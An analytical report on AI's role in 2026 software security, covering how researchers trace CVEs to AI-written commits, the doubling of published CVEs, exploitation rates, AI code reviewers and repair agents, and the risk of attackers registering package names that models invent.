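Most repository studies count scanner warnings, many of which point to flaws that attackers could never use. Published vulnerabilities are usually stronger evidence because someone has found and reported each one in a real product. Researchers trace individual vulnerabilities back to whoever wrote the flawed code, and they also look for AI's influence on the total number of CVEs, which more than doubled in 2026.

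### Tracing a flaw back to its commit

Hanqing Zhao's team at Georgia Tech traces individual vulnerabilities for its tracker, the Vibe Security Radar. The team starts with flaws that are already public and works backwards:

1. It collects advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, from several databases. Some have a CVE number and some have only a number from another database, such as GitHub's.
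2. It looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, using links in the advisory or in the National Vulnerability Database. If there are none, it searches GitHub for commits that mention the advisory's number.
3. It traces the lines that the fix changed back to the commit that introduced them.
4. It checks the introducing commit for signatures of 40 AI coding tools, and ignores bots that only run builds or update components.
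5. It has a language model judge whether the signed commit caused the flaw. The model first reads the fix to work out what went wrong and which files matter, then examines each signed commit. The team drops a case if the model judges every signed commit unrelated to the flaw or unlikely to have caused it.

The third step uses a method called SZZ, after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ assumes that the lines a fix deletes are the ones that contained the flaw. If the shop repaired its lookup page, the fixing commit would look like this, with a minus sign before each deleted line and a plus sign before the new one:

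```diff
- query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
- db.execute(query)
+ db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", (name,))
```

Git, the program that stores the history of most codebases, has a `blame` command that shows which commit last changed each line. A researcher runs it on the version just before the fix. If both lines deleted by the fix date from a commit in January, SZZ identifies that commit as the introducing commit.

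This works well for a simple injection flaw, but SZZ has several known weaknesses. The last commit to change a line may only have reformatted or moved it. A fixing commit may also rename a variable or tidy a nearby function, and SZZ will then attribute the flaw to whoever wrote those lines too.

SZZ can trace a vulnerability to a line that was harmless when it was written. Suppose a programmer writes a function that opens a file by name, and at first only the program itself supplies the name. Two years later, an AI agent adds a feature that passes in names typed by visitors, so a visitor can now open any file on the server. If the maintainers fix the old function, SZZ attributes the vulnerability to the programmer, although the agent's commit created it.

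SZZ works least well when the flaw is missing code. To fix the shop's invoice page, a programmer would add a check that the customer is allowed to see the invoice, and might not delete anything, leaving no deleted line to trace. Some versions trace the neighbouring lines instead, but whoever wrote those lines may have had nothing to do with the omission. Several tests suggest that models often leave out this kind of protection, so SZZ could be missing some of the flaws that matter most in a count of AI's mistakes.

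The model in the last step can correct some of these errors, but it reviews only commits with an AI signature. It can therefore catch cases where SZZ wrongly attributed a vulnerability to an AI tool, but not cases where SZZ wrongly attributed one to a person. According to the project's description of its method, the model is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and may misjudge borderline cases. Recent entries in the tracker list GPT-5.4 High instead. The description gives no error rate for either model.

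### 78 flaws in eleven months

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* linked 6 CVEs to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The tracker's total since May 2025 had reached 78 by March 24. Agents' share of GitHub pull requests has more than doubled since then, so the count is weak evidence about the present.

One of the 78 is in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps. An owner can restrict it to a list of approved users. On Feishu, a workplace chat app, OpenClaw should have checked only the sender's permanent ID against this list, but it also accepted a match with the sender's display name, which users can change themselves. An attacker could get in by changing their display name to an approved user's ID. The tracker attributes this flaw to Claude Code.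 A scanner would probably miss both this flaw and the one on the shop's invoice page.

Growth in CVEs generally is too small to explain the increase from 6 to 35. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from the AI research group Epoch AI, shows that monthly CVEs rose by 39% between January and March, so the AI-linked share rose from about 0.14% to 0.59%. But a single project can substantially change counts this small. Zhao's team had confirmed about 20 cases in OpenClaw when the team's overall total was 74, and OpenClaw accounted for five of the ten most recent entries on the March 24 list. If all 20 had been published in March, all other projects combined would have had 15 that month, the same as the total for February.

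The tracker rated 43 of its 78 flaws (55%) high or critical. In Epoch AI's data, about 45% of all scored CVEs published from May 2025 to March 2026 had those ratings. The difference is weak evidence that AI-introduced flaws are more severe, because the tracker has few cases and many of them come from one project.

Zhao's count is a lower bound because many AI tools leave no trace. He thinks Claude Code appears most often in the tracker mainly because it signs its commits. The tracker can miss a lot even when a project's use of AI is well known. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories, and Zhao says its developers relied heavily on vibe coding, but they had removed most of the AI signatures.

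He estimates that the true number across open-source software was five to ten times what his team had detected, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. This is an informed guess based on projects he knows. If AI had introduced all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, the true number for that project would be 15 times what the team detected. But nobody has shown that AI introduced them all, and a project built mainly with agents isn't typical. To test his estimate, researchers could take a random sample of recently introduced vulnerabilities without signatures and ask the programmers how they wrote the code, although some wouldn't answer or wouldn't remember.

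### What the 78 can be divided by

The team scanned 46,831 advisories and found 78 AI-linked cases, or 0.17%. But it could trace only advisories for which it found a fix, which were about 24% of the total, or roughly 11,200. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of those.

Most published vulnerabilities are in older code, so the 0.7% figure doesn't show that AI-written code is very secure, even though AI writes far more than 0.7% of new code. Suppose a program contains 100,000 lines from each of the last ten years, and AI wrote half of last year's lines and none of the earlier ones. AI then wrote 5% of the program. If AI-written and human-written lines are equally likely to contain a flaw, and searchers are equally likely to find it, AI will account for about 5% of the program's published vulnerabilities, even though it wrote half of last year's code.

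If only one in five of those AI flaws comes from a signed commit, a tracker will report an AI share of about 1%. It would report the same share if every AI flaw were signed but AI-written code had only about a fifth as many flaws per line as human code, so we can't tell from the percentage alone which is the case.

Zhao also says that Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in a recent month. Comparing this with the 0.7% isn't useful, because the 4% describes new code. Many public commits also go into personal projects and exercises for which nobody will request a CVE.

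The project's data could support a better comparison. The team has a dated introducing commit for every advisory it can trace. It could take only the flaws introduced since May 2025, in projects where some commits have AI signatures, and compare the number of flaws per line added in signed and unsigned commits. The model would have to review the unsigned commits as strictly as the signed ones, or the comparison would favor AI. Some of the unsigned code would still be AI-written, but the two groups would be about the same age and would have received similar attention from people looking for flaws.

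Closed-source software would still be missing. A company can fix a flaw and publish a CVE without letting anyone see the code, so outsiders can't trace the flaws in many widely used commercial products.

### Why the number of CVEs doubled

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, according to VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tally, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. The total exceeded earlier forecasts. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* gives one forecast in its title, and in September experts were projecting 96,000, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. By December 5, Epoch AI had counted 109,348.

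| Month | CVEs published | Rated high or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 3,983 | 41% |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 48% |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 45% |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 56% |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 50% |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 46% |

The severity column, calculated from Epoch AI's data, suggests that the extra records are not mainly minor flaws. But the table doesn't show when the flawed code was written, because Epoch AI's dates are publication dates. A vulnerability is introduced on one date and discovered on another, and its record is published later still.

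Imagine two companies that each published 50 vulnerabilities last year and 200 this year:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws last year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share found last year | 5% | 5% |
| Undiscovered flaws this year | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share found this year | 20% | 5% |
| Vulnerabilities published this year | 200 | 200 |

Company A searched harder and will be safer once it has fixed what it found. Company B's software has become much worse. Anyone who sees only the published records can't tell the companies apart.

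The speed of the increase suggests that most software is closer to Company A. According to *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), major software vendors and large open-source projects published about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Their products contain many years of code. Developers couldn't have replaced most of it in two months, but they can start searching all of it with a new model in a day. Mozilla's 271 fixes came from such a search.

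Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help. At the 2025 pace, there would have been about 43,800 CVEs by the end of November. There were 106,057, so the increase makes up about 59% of the total. For AI to have helped find more than half of all the year's flaws, it must have helped find at least 85% of the increase, or else many flaws that people would previously have found without it.

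Far fewer CVEs openly credit AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help for the first half of 2026. That is about 3% of the CVEs Epoch AI counted for those months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs as of November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total.

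The true share found with AI is certainly higher than these counts, but nobody knows by how much. CVE records have no standard field for AI's role in finding a flaw, just as commits have no reliable label for its role in writing code. Google's security researchers add that cloud companies often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a CVE (summarized in Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic's public list also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products with Anthropic's model and quietly fix. Leaving out these quietly fixed flaws makes AI's role in finding flaws look smaller, but they can't help explain the rise in CVEs because they never become CVEs.

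Other changes also raised the total. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists several, including organisations clearing their backlogs, more advisories from GitHub, more software, and open-source projects getting sustained attention for the first time. Greig reports many of the disclosures came from a few vendors, among them Oracle and the router company Totolink. The count was rising long before coding agents, with submissions to the National Vulnerability Database up 263% between 2020 and 2025.

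New code must account for some of the increase. Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August in AI-related software, such as programs for running models or coordinating agents. Much of that software is only a few years old, and its developers probably use coding agents heavily. But these flaws make up less than 3% of Epoch AI's total for the same months, and the records don't show how many of them AI introduced.

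The Vibe Security Radar can't fill this gap because its 78 cases end in March, before most of the increase. Someone would need to trace a sample of the CVEs published in, say, October to the commits that introduced the flaws and count how many of those commits date from the past year. If most of the flaws were five or ten years old, AI-written code could not have caused much of the increase.

rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes another reader who suspects that people are reporting bugs faster than programmers write new ones. If so, and if maintainers fix what they receive, the stock of flaws is shrinking while the number of records grows. The commenter adds that the gain will last only if developers check new code just as closely before accepting it.

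### Records that don't describe a real danger

A CVE number doesn't guarantee that a vulnerability exists. The team behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, has assigned its own CVEs since February 2024, and in 2025 it published the third-highest number of any organisation. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) explains that the team knows some of its CVEs won't be actual vulnerabilities, but assigns them because "any bug could be a security bug". Epoch AI says the policy produced thousands of records for bug fixes, which inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. This makes the jump in 2026 look smaller than it would if the earlier totals had left those records out.

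AI also makes it easy to report flaws that turn out not to matter. VulnCheck says the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. By early November Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings across open-source projects, marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. Most of these findings are not CVEs, so the errors don't directly inflate the CVE total. But someone has to check each report before a record appears, and people checking thousands will probably let some bad ones through.

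The limits of human checking also affect when CVEs are published. Help Net Security notes that the count often dips because the people who process reports are on vacation or ill. In Epoch AI's data, the count fell to 3,009 in November 2025 and rose to 5,432 in December, an 80% increase that can't be explained by software becoming that much more vulnerable in a month.

### How many of the flaws attackers use

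Exploitation rates partly show whether the additional CVEs matter, because attackers have little reason to spend time on flaws they can't use. Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

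The two figures differ by a factor of six partly because they measure different things. VulnCheck counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months, then divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period to get 1.4%. The 495 could include a flaw published in 2023 and first exploited in 2026, so the share of 2026's flaws that attackers had used by June was probably lower than 1.4%. The organisations also use different sources and standards of evidence.

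Google's and VulnCheck's counts also show different trends. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is an increase from 10.5 a month to about 18 (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). VulnCheck's total rose only 10% from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose 45%, according to The Next Web. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* reports that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at about 200 in the first half of 2026 compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

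Even Google's steeper increase isn't evidence that programmers are writing worse code, because Google attributes most of it to flaws that were already public and had a fix. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study those fixes and build attacks faster. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit can also fall without code improving. If a new search tool adds 10,000 old flaws to the record and attackers ignore them all, the share falls.

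Flaws found by AI seem to be exploited about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws it identified, or 1.3%. Google found that 50% of the flaws AI had probably discovered allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers use their agents to search important targets.

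These figures for flaws found by AI are easily confused with figures for flaws in AI-written code. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered CVE-2026-1731, a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. The CVE is evidence of what AI can find, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the flawed code.

### Counting by the year the code was written

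A better measure of code quality would group vulnerabilities by the year the flawed code was written and divide their number by the lines of code written that year. If AI is making new code less secure, code from 2026 should have more flaws per line than code from 2021 had at the same age.

Published CVEs alone can't provide that comparison, because people have had five more years to find the flaws from 2021. Scanning a current codebase and sorting the results by the age of each line would also be unfair, because maintainers have already removed many flaws from the older lines. The newer lines would look worse even if programmers wrote both equally well.

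Researchers could get around both problems by going back to old versions. They would choose projects with long histories, retrieve each project as it stood at the end of 2021 and at the end of 2026, and pick out the lines written during that year. They would then have the same model search both sets with the same budget per line, and have experts confirm what it found. The results might look like this:

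| Code written in | New lines | Vulnerabilities found | Found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100,000 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 2026 | 300,000 | 180 | 0.6 |

In this invented example, density seems to have fallen by a quarter, but the model may not have searched both sets equally well, even with the same budget. It may have seen public fixes for the 2021 code during training, which would make those flaws easier to find. The newer code may also contain more missing checks, which are harder to spot than injections.

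The researchers could measure the difference by planting new flaws of several types in both sets and counting how many the model finds. Suppose it finds 80% of the planted flaws in the 2021 code and 60% of those in the 2026 code. The estimated number of real flaws is then 80 / 0.8 = 100 for 2021 and 180 / 0.6 = 300 for 2026. Both years have 1.0 flaws per 1,000 lines, so the apparent improvement came entirely from the model finding a smaller share of the flaws in the 2026 code. The correction works only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as natural ones, which the researchers could check by having people search part of the code independently.

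Even then, a change between 2021 and 2026 would reflect all the new code in those projects, whether people or AI wrote it. Programming languages, frameworks and review practices also changed over those years. To estimate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare projects that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it late, or use records from companies that log which lines their AI tools wrote.

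## What follows as software is written with less human review

As agents write more code and people read less of it, security will depend more on whether AI can catch vulnerabilities before a team accepts the code, and on how quickly people fix the ones that get through. The accounting identity shows how good that review and repair would have to be.

### Three scenarios for one team

The team in the earlier example starts the year with 500 vulnerabilities and uses AI to write 300,000 lines of code, with 0.7 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The table compares what happens if the team carries on as before, adds an automatic reviewer that removes 70% of new vulnerabilities before merging, or uses AI to remove three times as many old ones.

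| | More code, same checks | Automatic review | AI repairs old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in new code | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Removed before merging | 0 | 147 | 0 |
| Removed from existing code | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Stock after one year | 610 | 463 | 410 |

If the checks stay the same, the number of flaws a team introduces depends on the volume of code multiplied by the density of flaws in it. If volume rose by 29%, as in the Cursor study, and density fell by 14%, as the failure rate did in Veracode's latest tests, the team would introduce about 11% more flaws than before (1.29 × 0.86 = 1.11). This is a rough guess, because neither figure describes a typical team, and a small change in either could turn the increase into a decrease. But if agents tripled the team's output, the same fall in density would result in about 2.6 times as many flaws as before.

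The most important measure of automatic review is the share of new flaws it removes, minus any that its repairs add. The team can fix 100 flaws a year after merging, so review has to remove a net 110 of the 210 new ones, or 52%, to keep the number of unfixed flaws from growing.

If AI repairs old code instead, the team has to remove more than 210 flaws a year to reduce the stock. It can't remove 300 every year, because it would run out of old flaws. If it finds and fixes 60% of the flaws present at the start of each year, the stock falls from 500 to 410, then to 374, and eventually levels off at 350, where 210 fixes a year balance 210 new flaws. Repairing old code can therefore lower the stock, but the level it settles at also depends on how many flaws people and models keep adding. Nobody knows what share a typical team could find and fix each year.

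### How much code people still read

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev subset. But in projects with both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agent pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the human ones.

AI did much of the reviewing. In projects with both ag
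ents' and human pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. Across the whole subset, a person took part in reviewing only 16% of the agents' pull requests. Some of these people were mainly giving instructions to AI tools. In the projects with both kinds, such instructions made up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests, compared with less than 2% on human ones.

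The person who started the agent may still have read the code before opening the pull request. Practice has also changed since the data end in August 2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of projects receiving agents' pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without a review, but only 13% did in February 2026. If the newer reviews resemble those that Duma and colleagues studied, AI wrote many of them.

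Two other findings suggest that people haven't simply stopped checking AI's work. In the AI research projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the review gap between AI pull requests and others disappears when every contributor is given equal weight, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

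So people don't seem to accept agents' code without review much more often than they accept each other's. But if they review only a minority of either kind, the amount of unreviewed code will grow as more code is written, unless they review more.

### Whether AI reviewers catch vulnerabilities

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether AI can review code in place of people. The researchers collected 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. For most of them, they checked that the change had introduced the flaw by running the same attack on the code before the change, after it, and after the later fix.

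Each AI reviewer received the change, its commit message and the rest of the code, but no hint about the flaw. It had to explain what caused the vulnerability, and it received no credit for flagging the right line with the wrong explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers. It was also one of the models tested, but another model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found | Correct in its first finding | Cost per review |
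|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | $0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | $0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | $0.02 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | $3.33 |

The middle column has ranges because the judge didn't always identify which finding it had credited. The differences among the top four models could be due to chance.

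These results are impressive because every flaw had passed the projects' own checks and been merged. The best models found about three quarters of the flaws, and some of those models cost less than a dollar per review. The sample leaves out the flaws that human reviewers caught, which may be easier for AI to find too.

In 68% of the cases where a model missed a vulnerability, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. In one case, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing at memory that the program might already have released. All eight models commented on the file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic error. A developer who followed such advice might change the code and leave the vulnerability in place.

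The models also found only 51.5% of logic errors on average, compared with 73.1% of memory flaws. The missing check on the shop's invoice page is closer to a logic error. The study covers only projects in C, C++ and Rust, so it doesn't show how well the models would review a typical web application.

Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms. A finding that didn't match the known flaw might have been a mistake or a different vulnerability, and nobody checked which. They also had the models review versions in which the flaw had been fixed. The judge credited a finding only if the flaw was present in the code, so it would have rejected any false alarm about a repaired flaw. The fact that it never ruled that a repaired flaw was still there therefore doesn't show that the models raised no such alarms. Seven of the eight models reported fewer problems after the repair, but only 4% to 31%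 fewer.

Developers might not use such a reviewer if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pull requests contain a vulnerability, and the reviewer catches 75 of them but raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Developers would have to look through 1,065 warnings to find 75 real problems.

The closest evidence on noise is about code review in general. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 pull requests that were reviewed only by AI and closed without merging. For 12 of the 13 review tools, less than 60% of the comments were useful on average. Rejected pull requests may attract worse reviews than usual, so these figures probably don't reflect the tools' typical performance.

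### When AI repairs what it finds

Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested having AI fix code before anyone accepts it. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, a second model looked for vulnerabilities, and the model that wrote the code then tried to fix them. Scanner findings fell by 42%. They fell by 57% when the model fixing the code also saw the scanners' reports, but this is weaker evidence because the same scanners were used to measure the result.

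The improvement was smallest for Claude Opus 4.8, whose code had the fewest findings to begin with. Repair removed only 9% of them, or 29% when the model had the scanners' reports. This may mean automatic repair will help less as models' first drafts improve. Between 15% and 22% of repairs, depending on the model and method, also added at least one new type of finding.

A repair can also stop an attack without removing the flaw behind it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on repairing 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The top three agents stopped the original attack in more than 97% of cases, but their success rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that exploited the same flaw. Only about half of the patches also kept the program working as it should.

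In one example from an earlier set of tasks, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, packed a function's arguments incorrectly, which made another part of the program read the wrong memory. The agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still packed the arguments incorrectly, and another function could still trigger the flaw.

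Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so the agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample. Even so, a team that reruns only the original attack can't tell a real repair from a superficial one.

To apply these results to the automatic review scenario, suppose an AI reviewer catches 75% of the team's 210 new flaws, 80% of the repairs work, and one repair in five adds a new flaw. The reviewer catches about 158 flaws and the repairs remove 126 of them, which leaves 84, but the repairs also add about 32. The team then accepts about 116 flaws, more than the 100 it can fix later, so its stock of unfixed flaws still grows. If every repair worked and added nothing, only about 53 flaws would remain. The rates come from different kinds of tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the stock can grow even with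 a good catch rate if some repairs fail or add flaws.

### How fast maintainers fix reported flaws

The best public record of how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed covers those that Anthropic's models find in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

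| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 650 vulnerabilities a month and maintainers patched about 100. Maintainers have had little time to fix the recently reported ones. Even in 2021, software vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability, according to Google Project Zero figures cited by Shen and colleagues.

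VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September. But VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so the dashboard's count of 629 may be closer to the true number. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, and some of these may not describe real vulnerabilities.

The growing backlog doesn't mean these projects are becoming less secure, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them. Nobody has counted how many new flaws the 680 projects added over the same period, so the total number of flaws in them could be rising or falling.

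A patch also has to reach users. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if few people have installed it. Developers sometimes add a fix to a project's main branch but not to its released versions (Bressers, 2026, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). Attackers can then study the fix before users of the released versions can install it. Bressers says that finding these missing fixes used to be very hard and is now very easy, which helps attackers as well as defenders.

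### The November outages

Fixing software quickly can also break it. In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple, among others. US officials told Congress that the push to fix vulnerabilities was partly to blame.

There is little public evidence that a push to fix vulnerabilities caused the recent tech outages. In *Incidents in the news* (2026), Hochstein listed nine incidents and found explicit reports of vulnerability patching for only one, at the NSA. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the FAA's problems began when workers replaced copper wire with fiber-optic cable and the extra data overwhelmed an older system. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

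Gioino (2026) writes in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* that the research chief at Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, thought the timing was partly a coincidence and saw a falling trend. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to patch. Warner may be right about some of the outages, but nobody has published enough detail to show how many. If companies respond by testing patches for longer, they may have fewer outages but leave known vulnerabilities open for longer.

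### The same mistake in many projects

The scenarios count flaws in one team's code, but Zhao's concern was that many teams will have the same flaw. Suppose 1,000 projects need the same function, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If people write the functions independently, about 50 will be flawed, and the number will nearly always be between 35 and 65. If all 1,000 projects use the same answer from a model, and that answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected number is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

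Real code falls between these extremes. Models vary their answers, projects give them different surrounding code, and people also make shared mistakes when they copy from the same tutorial. A shared flaw also helps defenders in one way, because a single search can find every copy and the model's maker can try to prevent new ones. Attackers have the advantage wherever nobody runs that search or installs the fix.

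Evidence that AI tools repeat the same mistake across projects is still limited. Rabbi and colleagues found that a few types of flaw, such as slow text-search patterns, injection and path traversal, recurred in agents' security pull requests. But two injection flaws can differ enough that an attack on one won't work on the other.

AI reviewers share blind spots. All eight models in the study by Yang and colleagues missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. If their errors had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been about 0.05, given the catch rates in the table. Some flaws are probably hard for any reviewer, human or AI, so similar training may not be the main cause of the overlap. Adding more AI reviewers therefore helps less than one would expect from their individual scores. The three best together found about nine in ten flaws, and the other five added little.

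### Packages that don't exist

The clearest evidence of shared mistakes comes from the names of packages, pieces of ready-made code that programmers install from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can look for names that models tend to make up, register one, and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's recommendation then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

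In an earlier study, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names, 81% of which came from only one model each.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, on the same prompts and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages didn't exist. The best 2024 model already had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models had barely improved, although the open-weight DeepSeek had caught up with them.

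The five models had 104 invented package names in common. These were 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they made up 42% of the times a model named a package that didn't exist. An attacker could therefore reach users of several companies' models by registering a small number of names. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from tutorials, or apply the same naming patterns too widely. About half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character. Registry rules prevent outsiders from registering some of the shared names.

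Few attackers seem to have taken advantage so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and only one of those packages was known to contain malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names. This had no detectable effect on registrations, though only a large effect would have been detectable. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

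Smaller models that people run on their own computers may invent package names more often. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automatic check flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models, but only half of those, about 11% of the total, were made up.

Agents may avoid some of these mistakes because trying to install a missing package produces an error they can respond to. But once an attacker has registered the missing package's name, the installation succeeds. It would be safer to let agents install only packages that the team has already approved.

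### Whether flawed code trains the next model

Flaws in AI-written code could also affect future models. Jessica Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raised this possibility in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024). When programmers publish flawed code that a model wrote, AI companies may collect it to train new models, which could then learn to repeat the flaws.

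Training on AI-written code doesn't necessarily make models worse. A simple version of the feedback loop is:

**next model's density = *g* × (human share × human density + AI share × last model's density)**

Here *g* is the density of flaws in a model's code divided by the density in its training code. Suppose human code has 1 flaw per 1,000 lines, and AI wrote half of the training code. If *g* is 1, the density in the model's code stays at 1 however many times the cycle repeats. If *g* is 1.2, it starts at 1.2 and climbs towards 1.5. If *g* is 0.8, perhaps because the company filters out insecure examples, it starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.67.

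There is some evidence that models reproduce public code. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' original fixes, which the models may have seen in training. But those were repairs, so the same process can spread good code as well as bad. Rabbi and colleagues cite evidence that security can get worse when AI generates code repeatedly, but this is different from training a new model on that code.

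So far, models don't seem to be getting worse at writing secure code. The average pass rate in Veracode's tests held steady and then rose while the amount of AI-written code online was growing. Better training may have hidden some damage from that code, though. To test CSET's argument directly, a company could train two models on data that differ only in the share of AI-written code, then give both the same security tests.

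### Who is likely to benefit first

The case for optimism is stronger for finding flaws than for repairing them. AI reviewers can catch many vulnerabilities that careful projects missed, and at low cost. But agents' patches often fail stricter tests, and maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws Anthropic has reported. This evidence does not rule out a large improvement, but that would require faster and better repairs as well as more discoveries.

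Large, well-maintained projects are likely to benefit first because they can fix the flaws AI finds. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws in Firefox. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. It also links to a report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked. If so, developers may be working through the easier flaws in Linux, or people may be searching less.

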